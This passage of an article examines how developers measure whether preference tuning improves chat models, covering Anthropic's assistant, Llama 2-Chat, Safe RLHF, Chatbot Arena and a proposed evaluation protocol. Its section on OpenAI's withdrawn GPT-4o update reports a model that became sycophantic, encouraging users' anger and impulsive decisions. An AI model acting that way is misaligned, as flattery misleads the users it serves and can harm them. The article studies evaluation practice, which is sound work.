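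The method also treats every choice as independent, although a typical conversation contained about four choices by one person on one topic. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. If 20 people made all the choices and the correlation within raters were 0.04, as in the earlier example, the data would be worth at most 500 independent choices, however many were collected. For two evenly matched models, the margin of error would then be about 30 Elo points. Large leads would still be clear, but small differences between successive versions might fall within that margin.

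#### How the prompt comes to depend on the model

In a live chat, only the rater's first message is free of the models' influence. Suppose a rater asks for help with dinner, and one model responds with a recipe while the other responds with a question about what is in the fridge. If the rater picks the recipe, the next message may be about oven temperatures, and both models have to continue from the recipe, which only one of them wrote. The same model might have ended up in a different conversation if it had been paired with a different model, so Elo scores from different pairings are based on different prompts.

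The team found that this matters. During training, the reward model scored the assistant's answers to held-out prompts. When the team converted these scores to Elo points, they predicted a significantly larger gain than the crowdworkers' votes showed. To find out why, the researchers compared four measures of the same versions:

| Measure | Who judged | On which conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score during training | Reward model | Held-out prompts |
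| Average score in live chats | Reward model | Crowdworkers' chats |
| Elo from the reward model's choices | Reward model | Crowdworkers' chats |
| Elo from people's choices | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' chats |

The top two rows use the same judge, so the difference between them shows the effect of changing the conversations. The bottom two rows use the same conversations and scoring method, so the difference between them shows how much the reward model and the crowdworkers disagreed. Changing the conversations explained a significant part of the gap. On the held-out prompts, the assistant wrote only the last answer in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the live tests the two competing models wrote all the answers.

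A developer who relied on the reward model and saved prompts would therefore have overstated the gain that people saw in live chats. Live chats are closer to real use, but they aren't always the better test, because saved prompts let the developer give many models and raters exactly the same task.

The team's comparison with professional writers also suggests that rankings depended on the prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless version of the assistant to the writers 56% of the time, and a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. These results were inconsistent with the two versions' other Elo scores. The researchers attributed this to the writers' prompts, many of which they called "softball questions", and advised caution about the result. It is therefore a poor basis for claiming that the assistant wrote as well as professionals.

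#### Changes during the project

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of crowdworkers changed and that its quality probably improved. Partway through, they also sent regular workers suggestions for more advanced conversations. They had selected these workers mainly for how well they wrote, without checking their choices between answers. They later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for researchers and labelers in OpenAI's summarization study.

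These changes would have seriously confounded a comparison between separate rounds. The untuned models' Elo scores were closer together than in an earlier Anthropic study. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in sampling, but suggested that the workers, or their expectations after weeks with better models, might also have changed. An Elo score from one study is therefore a poor baseline for another, even when both come from the same company.

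The change in sampling could have affected the side-by-side results too. Top-p sampling stops a model from choosing very unlikely words. Raters preferred the RLHF models without it, so the team turned it off for every model, including the untuned baseline. Untuned models are more likely to go wrong by choosing an unlikely word, so this choice may have exaggerated the gain from RLHF. Using the best setting for each model would have been fairer.

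When the team tested programming, they tried ten combinations of temperature and top-p for each model and still found that RLHF helped. However, prompting the untuned programming model with a couple of coding examples helped slightly more.

The comparison was otherwise careful. Some models took longer because they generated several answers and showed only the best. The interface therefore held back both answers until both were complete, to prevent raters from recognising the slower model.

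The team also checked their claim that collecting fresh preferences each week improved the assistant. Their best model had about 20% more training data than its predecessor and better training settings, so they trained two new models with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. Crowdworkers still clearly preferred the one whose data included comparisons of newer models' answers. The researchers note that the newer data may also have come from better labelers, in which case the gain would remain but its explanation would be different.

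RLHF clearly made the assistant more appealing to these crowdworkers, but its exact Elo lead is much less certain because it depends on who the crowdworkers were, what they chatted about and how the models sampled their words.

### Llama 2-Chat

The human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat is larger and better documented, but it does not measure the effect of preference tuning. Meta's chart of progress from the first SFT version through successive rounds of RLHF shows win rates against ChatGPT according to Meta's own reward models and GPT-4. Meta also had people evaluate major versions, but the human results it reported in detail compare the finished models with rivals such as ChatGPT, Falcon and Vicuna.

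The largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Splitting the ties evenly gives it a win rate of 51.8%. If each of the 4,173 prompts counts as one independent comparison, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the lead is just large enough to be statistically significant. Shared raters would widen the confidence interval, probably enough to include 50%. Touvron and colleagues claimed only that their model was "competitive with ChatGPT", which the data support.

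With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version had a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT. The prompts were different, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the chart of progress. Human raters might have found a smaller gain from RLHF than GPT-4 did.

#### Prompts and system prompts

Conversations with several turns pose the same problem as Anthropic's live chats, and Meta handled it well. To collect these prompts, annotators talked to ChatGPT, talked to Llama 2-Chat, alternated between the two, or picked the better answer at each turn. This kept either model from benefiting much from having written most of the earlier conversation. However, raters judged only the final answer, so the results do not show which model was better to work with over a whole task.

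The system prompt mattered more. In the main evaluation, ChatGPT received the same long instruction as Llama 2-Chat to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. When the researchers removed the instruction from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's wins rose from 36% to 44%, and from 36% to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. The instruction apparently helped ChatGPT, perhaps because it closely matched what raters were looking for. Meta's headline result therefore came from the setting that was less favourable to its own model. Given the size of this change, a two-point lead is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

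#### Agreement between raters

Three annotators judged each pair on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The team measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which has the general form

AC2 = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic counts similar ratings, such as "better" and "slightly better", as partial agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lower when the models were closely matched, as in the comparison with ChatGPT.

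Annotators may disagree because of random mistakes, which would shrink the measured lead, or because of stable differences in taste, which would make the result depend on whom Meta had hired. AC2, a measure of agreement, cannot distinguish between the two. In earlier experiments, using five annotators instead of three had not changed the results significantly, which suggests that a few more annotators of the same kind would have made little difference.

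#### The limitations Meta listed

Touvron and colleagues listed four limitations of their human evaluations:

- Four thousand prompts cannot cover everything people use the models for.
- The set had no prompts about coding or reasoning. (One of the printed examples is a percentage problem labelled "reasoning", so there may have been a few.)
- Raters judged only the last answer in a conversation.
- Ratings are subjective and noisy, and other prompts or instructions could give other results.

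On factual questions, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's style when both answers were correct, so its lead there is not evidence that it made fewer errors. The paper also reports no trend in win rate with the number of words, but the word count combined the prompt and the answer, so it does not show whether raters favoured the longer of two answers.

In a separate safety evaluation with about 2,000 hostile prompts, raters applied content standards that the team thought were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat. A company's own standards are reasonable for checking whether tuning had the intended effect, but less so for ranking the company's model against others.

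Meta's training data show how misleading a sequential comparison could have been. The company collected 14 weekly batches of preferences, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it hired more annotators. It also asked for harder prompts over time. The share of pairs that annotators found nearly equal rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to both answers coming from better models, which made it harder to choose between them, but someone might take it as a sign that tuning had stopped helping.

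### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B, a small model trained on example answers, in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Their method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then tunes the chat model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

A claim about successive rounds would be weak if raters had scored Alpaca in the first month and Beaver-v3 in the last. Here, evaluators compared the models in pairs on the same prompts, and the researchers fitted the Elo scores to win rates "between all models". The raters thus judged the rounds against one another, although the paper does not give dates for the ratings. GPT-4 made the same comparisons:

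| Gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Elo points | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, people | +363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, people | +237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 | +268.31 | 82% |

The researchers call the two sets of evaluations "almost consistent", which is fair for harmlessness. But the helpfulness gain was 119 points larger in the human evaluations than in GPT-4's. An AI judge can therefore understate a gain as well as overstate it.

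The two decimal places suggest far more precision than the study probably had. For n independent judgments and a win rate p,

margin of error in Elo points ≈ 1.96 × 174/√(n × p × (1 − p))

With 500 judgments and a win rate of 89%, this is about 49 points. The paper does not give the actual number of judgments. The overall gain is so large that even a small study would probably have detected it, but smaller changes between rounds are harder to assess.

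#### Prompts aimed at earlier versions

Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that made it produce harmful answers. They used most of these prompts for training and put 10% in the test set, which also included prompts on 14 kinds of harm and prompts from public datasets.

The safety test favours the later models. The attackers aimed some of the test prompts at the weak points of Beaver-v1 and v2, then used similar prompts to train the models that followed. Nobody had been able to collect attacks on Beaver-v3 in the same way. Some of the apparent progress between rounds may therefore reflect better handling of known attacks. This is less of a problem for the comparison with Alpaca, because the attackers did not design these prompts around its weaknesses.

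Many of the test prompts concern safety, so the helpfulness score may also be a poor guide to ordinary requests such as editing a letter.

Crowdworkers also labelled each model's answers individually as safe or harmful. The harmful share fell from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. A change in the labelers' standards would not cancel out here as it does in a paired comparison, but it would have to be very large to explain a fall of 50 points, and the paired votes also showed an improvement in safety.

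#### How closely raters followed the researchers

The project's annotators had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers to qualify, and 70 of about 200 candidates did. The researchers inspected at least a tenth of each batch of training data and required 90% agreement before accepting it. They did not require full agreement, partly because doing so might have introduced more of their own biases.

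Annotators agreed with one another on only 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but two people who each match the same answer key 90% of the time must agree with each other at least 80% of the time. The inspections may therefore have measured whether researchers found a label acceptable after seeing it, which is a much easier standard than choosing the same label independently.

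#### What people did not judge

The human ratings support the claim that three rounds of tuning improved Alpaca. They do not support the paper's other main claim, that Safe RLHF balances helpfulness and harmlessness better than other methods, because GPT-4 produced the win rates against conventional RLHF and against tuning with fixed weights on the two goals.

The paper's scatter plots of helpfulness and harm after each round use scores from the researchers' own scoring models. On test data, these models agreed with people's rankings of answer pairs 74% of the time for helpfulness and 70% for harm. The scores are useful for quick checks during development, but a model tuned to score well on similar scoring models may get better scores than people would give it.

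### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become too agreeable, sometimes encouraging users' anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing the model with users before the release did not prevent this.

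OpenAI had run an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This design avoids many of the confounds in a sequential comparison, because both versions are in use at the same time. The results seemed to show that users liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company sided with the users.

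The test probably measured what users liked. This was a problem because when users share a preference for agreement, even a careful comparison will favor the more agreeable model. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so OpenAI was training the model on one form of user approval and then using user approval to decide whether the training had worked. Its release process had no separate test for sycophancy.

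The update combined several changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Even a perfect comparison of the old and new versions would not have shown which change was responsible.

The episode is weaker evidence that developers should generally trust experts over users, because the testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. They were also a small group of insiders who spent time with each new model before launch, so their expectations could have influenced them. Only a record of many launches would show how often such misgivings prove right. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and will test for sycophancy directly.

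OpenAI's account omits how many users took part, how long the test lasted and how strongly users preferred the update, so outsiders can check little of it. The survey *Decoding Alignment* found similar gaps in Google's reports on Gemini. By contrast, the papers on Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2-Chat describe the raters' task and prompts in enough detail for readers to find the problems in their evaluations.

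### Llama 4 and the dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids many confounds by having people vote blind on side-by-side responses, though two closely matched models may not get enough votes to tell which is preferred. But if the leaderboard lists a different version from the one released, the votes are little evidence about the released model.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which puzzled users because it did not seem better to them than others ranked below it. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason, first noted by TechCrunch. Meta had entered a slightly different version from the public one, "optimized for conversationality". Comparing that score with an older Llama model's would have measured the improvement in a model that the public did not have.

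#### Choosing the best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena in one month before releasing Llama 4. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the Arena showed them too rarely. They disclosed this interest, and much of their analysis used public data.

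Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each gets 1,000 votes against an equal rival, the highest win rate will be about 3.2 points too high on average, or about 22 Elo points. This advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. If the original 1,000 votes end up as a tenth of the total, only about two Elo points of it remain, and if the Arena discards those votes, it disappears.

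The other is that voters really do like some versions more than others. Collecting more votes does not remove this advantage, and the votes alone are not enough to determine why voters prefer the chosen version. If it gives better answers, the selection has worked as intended, but if it wins because it is chattier or uses more bold text, the developer has selected for the voters' taste.

The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so companies cannot report their highest score from testing. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scores best. He is right that the rule leaves this incentive in place, although it limits how much a company gains from luck. The rule also depends on the listed model being the same as the released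 one, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee of that.

#### Unequal data and disappearing models

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The motive is reasonable, but the practice still gives the leading companies more examples of what voters ask and prefer.

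The researchers trained models with different amounts of such data to estimate how much it helps. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data help a model do well on Arena-like prompts. The charge of overfitting also requires that the model got no better at anything else, which this result alone does not show.

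Removing old models is a more direct problem for before-and-after claims. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly disappeared from the Arena's comparisons, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as removed. If a model's predecessor is gone before the new version arrives, voters never compare the two directly. The two models' ratings are then linked only through other models, while the voters and their prompts keep changing.

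*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites these findings about private testing and unequal access to data to argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. The findings don't establish this. Both problems can distort a ranking even if every voter rewards only accurate and useful answers, and neither shows how much of a model's popularity comes from persuasion.

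## How to run a comparison that can be believed

A developer who keeps the old model, or at least its answers, can avoid most of these problems. The protocol below tests the usual claim that people prefer a tuned model to the SFT model it came from.

### The protocol

1. Write down the claim and the plan before anyone rates an answer. The plan names the models, the kind of rater, the number of judgments, the rule for ties and the analysis. Without it, the developer can pick whichever result favours the new model. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of AI judges, describes a cheap way to do this. The researchers put their hypotheses and tests under version control before the first evaluation, sealed the sample and settings in a file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any edit, and dated every later change.

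2. Save the old model's answers and have current raters judge them beside the new model's. This removes changes in the raters and in their standards. Scorers for NAEP, the US national school tests, do something similar when they rescore answers from an earlier assessment. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that scorers rated again in 2020.

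3. Choose the prompts before seeing any answers, keep them out of both models' training data, and match the mix to the use that the claim is about. This removes gains that come from prompts suited to one model. Concentrating on the most revealing kinds of prompt rarely saves money. Lee proved that when many kinds of prompt each contribute a little to the difference between two models, no other allocation does substantially better in the worst case than sampling each kind in proportion to its use.

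4. Find good settings for each model on separate practice prompts, then freeze the system prompt, temperature and length limit. Generate one answer per prompt and keep it, however bad it is. This removes unfair handicaps and hand-picked answers.

5. Recruit held-out raters and give them no feedback on which answers the team likes. This removes the tastes peculiar to the training group and one source of demand effects.

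6. Assign prompts to raters at random. Otherwise the rater who most likes long answers might get all the essay prompts, and nobody could separate that taste from the effect of the prompts.

7. Hide the models' names, and show each model's answer on the left in a random half of each rater's comparisons. Hiding names reduces expectation effects, although a developer worried about demand may still want to measure its limits with open hints. Randomising the sides removes position bias. If raters pick the left answer 54% of the time when two answers are equally good, a model that always appears on the left gets a false preference margin of four points.

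8. Mix in some check items, including anchor items, questions with known answers and pairs in which both answers come from the same model. They reveal changed standards, approval of wrong answers and position bias, respectively.

9. Stop at the planned number of judgments. A developer who tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

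The protocol does not remove the effect of preferences that most raters share, such as a preference for longer responses. The known-answer items help with this, as does reporting a length-adjusted win rate beside the raw one.

### Using anchor items

Changes in rater severity cancel out in a side-by-side comparison, so anchor items matter most for absolute claims ("people found 80% of answers acceptable") and for comparisons with later rounds. Repeating fixed pairs of answers in each round is also useful, because a shift in raters' preferences between the same two answers means that their tastes have changed or that different people are rating.

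In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested anchors on AI judges that continuously score a product's output. The anchors were a fixed set of items that people had already labelled, and the judge rescored them at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li swapped the judge for another version of the model, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs.

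Li also ran an ordinary significance test on the anchors after every new observation, a common practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A developer who checks human raters' anchors every week needs a test designed for repeated use, or a fixed schedule with a stricter threshold.

Human raters may recognise an anchor they have seen before, so developers should scatter anchors among ordinary items and keep enough of them to rotate. Recognition is less of a problem with an AI judge that keeps no memory between calls. The anchors should also range from bad to excellent, because raters can become stricter only about good answers.

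For school tests, NCES says that agreement between the old and new scores should be about as high as agreement between two scorers was in the earlier year. Depending on the task, that level ranges from nearly 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question to an acceptable 60% on a complex six-point writing question. Agreement alone does not show whether scorers became stricter or just less consistent. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a report from the testing organisation ETS, describes the usual second check, which compares the average scores from the two occasions.

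### The analysis

Every judgment needs a record of who made it, on which prompt and with which model on the left. A logistic regression can then separate these influences:

log-odds that the rater prefers the new model = g + rater effect + prompt effect + b × side

Here "side" is ½ when the new model's answer is on the left and −½ when it is on the right, so b measures how much raters favor the answer on the left. The rater effect is positive for people who like the new model more than the average rater does, and the prompt effect is positive for prompts where the new model does better than average. The regression treats both effects as random draws from wider populations and estimates how much each varies.

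The gain, g, estimates how strongly a typical rater would prefer the new model on a typical prompt if position favored neither model. A g of 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%. The confidence interval around g shows how far the result might move with new raters and new prompts of the same kind. If each prompt gets only one judgment, the prompt's effect can't be separated from noise, so the prompt term drops out.

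This regression cannot represent ties. The plan can specify either dropping them or scoring the new model 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss and fitting an ordinary linear regression, which estimates the win rate directly. For ratings on a scale, the many-facet Rasch model is a similar option that includes a severity term for each rater. Sachdeva and Boudol advise treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

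A bootstrap reaches much the same answer with fewer assumptions. When every rater has judged every prompt, it works like this:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the prompts in the same way.
3. Calculate the win rate from the chosen raters' judgments of the chosen prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the win rates is the confidence interval.

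This is the first of three schemes that Pandita and colleagues set out. Another is for raters who work in separate groups, each with its own batch of items. It resamples the batches first, then the items and raters within them.

If each prompt has only one judgment, the developer should resample raters and keep each rater's prompts with them. Resampling the prompts separately would count the noise in single judgments too many times, and could make the interval about 1.7 times too wide. Neither method works well with very few raters, because a dozen people give only a rough idea of how much people differ, whatever the analysis.

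### A worked design

Suppose the smallest gain worth detecting is a preference margin of 0.05, or a win rate of 55%. By the usual formula, we need about 1,052 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Suppose also that the correlation within raters is 0.02, which means that win rates vary across raters with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. The table compares three ways to collect 1,800 judgments, each on a different prompt.

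| Raters | Judgments each | Equivalent independent judgments | Margin of error (points) | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 1,139 | 2.9 | 92% |
| 30 | 60 | 826 | 3.4 | 82% |
| 12 | 150 | 452 | 4.6 | 57% |

Only the first design meets the target. With 12 raters, the threshold for significance should also be slightly higher, which lowers the 57% to about 50%. Collecting more judgments from the same 12 raters would not meet the target, because any number of their judgments is equivalent to at most 12/0.02 = 600 independent ones. Meeting it takes at least 22 raters, even with unlimited judgments from each.

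The correlation of 0.02 is a guess, so the plan should allow for a higher one. At 0.04, the 60 raters' judgments carry as much information as 833 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the gain falls to a still respectable 82%. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties and are dropped from the analysis, each rater must judge about 38 pairs to produce 30 usable votes.

Using 1,800 prompts once each is better than using 600 prompts three times, because repeated judgments of a prompt reduce the noise from raters but not the error from the choice of prompts. A small set of repeats is still useful for measuring agreement between raters. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a second scorer rates 5% of responses in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones.

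### When the old model is gone

A developer who no longer has the old model can still rescue part of the comparison, depending on what remains.

| What remains | What the developer can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The old model's answers | Run the whole protocol on the saved prompts | How the old model would do on other prompts |
| Ratings from both rounds, with anchor items in each | Subtract the change in the anchors' ratings | Whether standards changed equally for the models' answers |
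| Ratings from both rounds, with some of the same raters | Remove differences in severity between raters | Any drift that all the raters shared |
| Comparisons of each model with the same rival | Link the two models through the rival | Whether raters' tastes changed |
| Ratings with nothing in common | Report the raw change and the largest plausible drift | Possibly even whether the model improved |

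Zhang and Esposito point out that a vendor can change the model it serves under a fixed name, so requesting an old model by name may not return the same model. Saving the old model's answers is safer than planning to generate them later.

Correcting with anchors removes bias but adds noise. Suppose the new model scores 0.30 points higher than the old one, while ratings of the anchors rise by 0.20. The corrected gain is 0.10. If one rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and each round has 400 ratings of the model and 100 of the anchors, the standard error is 0.085 for the raw gain and 0.19 for the corrected gain. The corrected gain is less biased, but it is too imprecise to show whether the model improved.

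Comparing two models through a shared rival also takes more judgments than comparing them directly, because each of the two comparisons gets only half of the judgments and their errors add up. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if all three models are closely matched, the indirect comparison needs about four times as many judgments in total for the same precision. If the rival beats both models 90% of the time, it needs about 11 times as many. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which studied AI judges, therefore recommends avoiding the strongest and weakest models as the shared opponent. With three models or fewer, it recommends comparing every pair directly, since this takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside model.

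Z-scoring, a popular way to correct for strict and lenient raters, can erase a real difference between models. It subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores and divides by the rater's standard deviation. This is reasonable when every rater has rated both models equally often. But if Ana rated only the old model and Cara only the new one, z-scoring gives both models an average of zero, which removes any real improvement along with the difference in severity.

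When the before and after ratings have nothing in common, no statistical method can recover the size of the gain, but other evidence may still show the direction of the change, as the support tickets did for the interviewing agent.

### Whether these practices make results more reliable

The best direct test comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, covering 15 sources of German translations and 13 of Chinese ones. They simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, then calculated how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in a second.

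Compared with assigning translations freely, having the same rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled this figure for German and raised it considerably for Chinese. With a fixed budget, rating documents once each worked better than rating half as many twice. Giving raters equal workloads helped for German but hurt for Chinese. Z-scoring helped most in studies that had not followed the other advice.

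Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking may still be wrong, because repeated studies would agree if every rater had the same bias. Their raters were expert translators, and crowd workers may behave differently.

Reproductions by other laboratories are a harder test, because the raters really are new. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, summarised the results of ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems. The results range from nearly identical to reversed:

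- In a study of paraphrases, raters chose which of two outputs was closer in meaning to the input. Two repeats, with 120 raters each, put the four systems in the original order with very similar scores.
- In a study of questions for children's stories, five new raters scored all three sources between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, but in the same order.
- In a comparison of two summarisation systems with four raters, one repeat agreed with the original and the other favoured the opposite system.
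- In a study of scientific definitions, two raters had both found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' outputs. A new pair found them in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the original winner came last.

In a sequential design, the new raters' lower scores for the story questions would have looked like a large decline in quality.

Belz and colleagues measure how much scores vary between an original study and its repeats, as a percentage of the average score. The mean variation was 16.35% when raters compared outputs with one another and 23.06% when they scored outputs separately, but these figures come from only 11 and 10 experiments. The median variation was slightly lower for separate scoring, at about 18% against about 20% for comparisons, so a few experiments with very high variation account for the higher mean.

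The evidence for using more raters is somewhat better. Among the 14 experiments with at least seven raters, variation was below 23% in all but one, which asked people to count contradicted facts. Still, nobody assigned the number of raters at random, and some studies with three raters also reproduced well. Simple tasks may explain part of the pattern.

In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce a study of fluency, and the reason is hard to diagnose. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of participants, and their own participants were more inclined to prefer one of the two responses. Any of these might explain the failure, and a better record of the original study would have narrowed the list.

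### Whether developers follow them

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a standard form for recording how a human evaluation was run. It covers how researchers chose the outputs, who rated them, what the raters saw and how the researchers processed the answers. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends filling in most of it before the study starts, which makes it a plan as well as a record. Shimorina and Belz (2022) admit that completing it takes substantial effort. Drawing on users' experience, Belz and Thomson (2025) improved the questions, clarified the instructions and added a new tool for completing the form in *HEDS 3.0*. A datasheet lets readers find a confound, but even a perfectly completed one does not make the study sound.

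In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, all with human evaluations of longer texts. More than half reported seven or fewer of 20 basic details about their evaluations.

| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Payment | 29% |
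| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| Filtering of poor-quality data | 6% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so the real situation is probably worse. However, some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them. The papers also cover many kinds of research, so the figures are only a rough guide to evaluations of preference tuning.

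Among papers that reported how many raters and items they used, the medians were three raters and 170 items. If those were 170 side-by-side judgments, split evenly between three people with a within-rater correlation of 0.02, they would carry as much information as about 80 independent judgments. A study of that size can reliably detect a win rate of about 68%, but not 55%.

Benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16.0% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed used any statistical testing. Conference rules do little to change this. Dhar and colleagues found that the ACL and NeurIPS author checklists both cover raters' instructions and pay, but neither has a specific item on experimental design or statistical power.

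### Cost and realism

Using many raters adds relatively little time. Suppose each rater needs an hour of training and each comparison takes five minutes. The design with 60 raters then takes 210 hours and the one with 12 takes 162. The larger group needs 30% more time but provides two and a half times as much information. Recruiting 60 suitable people may be the main obstacle, particularly for medical or legal prompts.

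AI judges can reduce the human work a little. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that an AI judge rate every item while people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts them poorly. The human ratings are used to correct the judge's errors, so the judge supplements human ratings but doesn't replace them.

How far the judge can reduce the number of human judgments needed depends on how well it predicts people's verdicts. For a simple average, the largest possible fractional reduction is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the DPO study, GPT-4 agreed with individual people at most 70% of the time when comparing DPO with PPO. For evenly split votes, that means a correlation of at most 0.4 and a reduction of at most 16%, which would take the worked design from 1,052 human judgments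 to about 884. A better judge would allow a larger reduction, but people disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can predict a single vote.

A more serious objection is that strict control makes a test less like real use. Paid raters judge saved prompts that other people wrote, often without acting on the answer or continuing the conversation. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic's assistant seemed to improve more on saved prompts than in live chats. Lee suggests open-ended prompts for realism and curated ones for ranking models on a small budget. However, a gain on curated prompts only supports claims about similar prompts.

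Most of the protocol, including randomising the sides, fixing the analysis in advance and keeping track of who rated what, does not make the task any more artificial. The saved prompts and paid raters do, so a developer can complement the controlled study with an A/B test on real users. The controlled study shows whether people prefer the new answers when they look closely, and the A/B test shows whether the change matters in ordinary use. Neither is enough alone. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests. If the results conflict, the developer should find out why before announcing a gain.

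### A checklist for reading a published claim

A result may still be right if one of these questions goes unanswered, and a very large margin can be credible despite several weaknesses. But a margin of a few points is credible only if nearly all the questions have good answers.

- Is the "before" model the one that preference tuning started from, with a good prompt and suitable settings?
- Did the same people judge both models' answers to the same prompts at the same time?
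- Where did the prompts come from, and could they favour one model?
- Did the raters also produce training data or get feedback from the developer?
- Could raters tell which model wrote an answer?
- How many people rated, and does the confidence interval allow for several judgments by the same person?
- How did the developer count ties?
- Did the developer choose the model version, measure or stopping point after seeing results?
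- Does anything besides preference, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, support the claim that the answers are better?
- Is the model that people rated the one the developer released?
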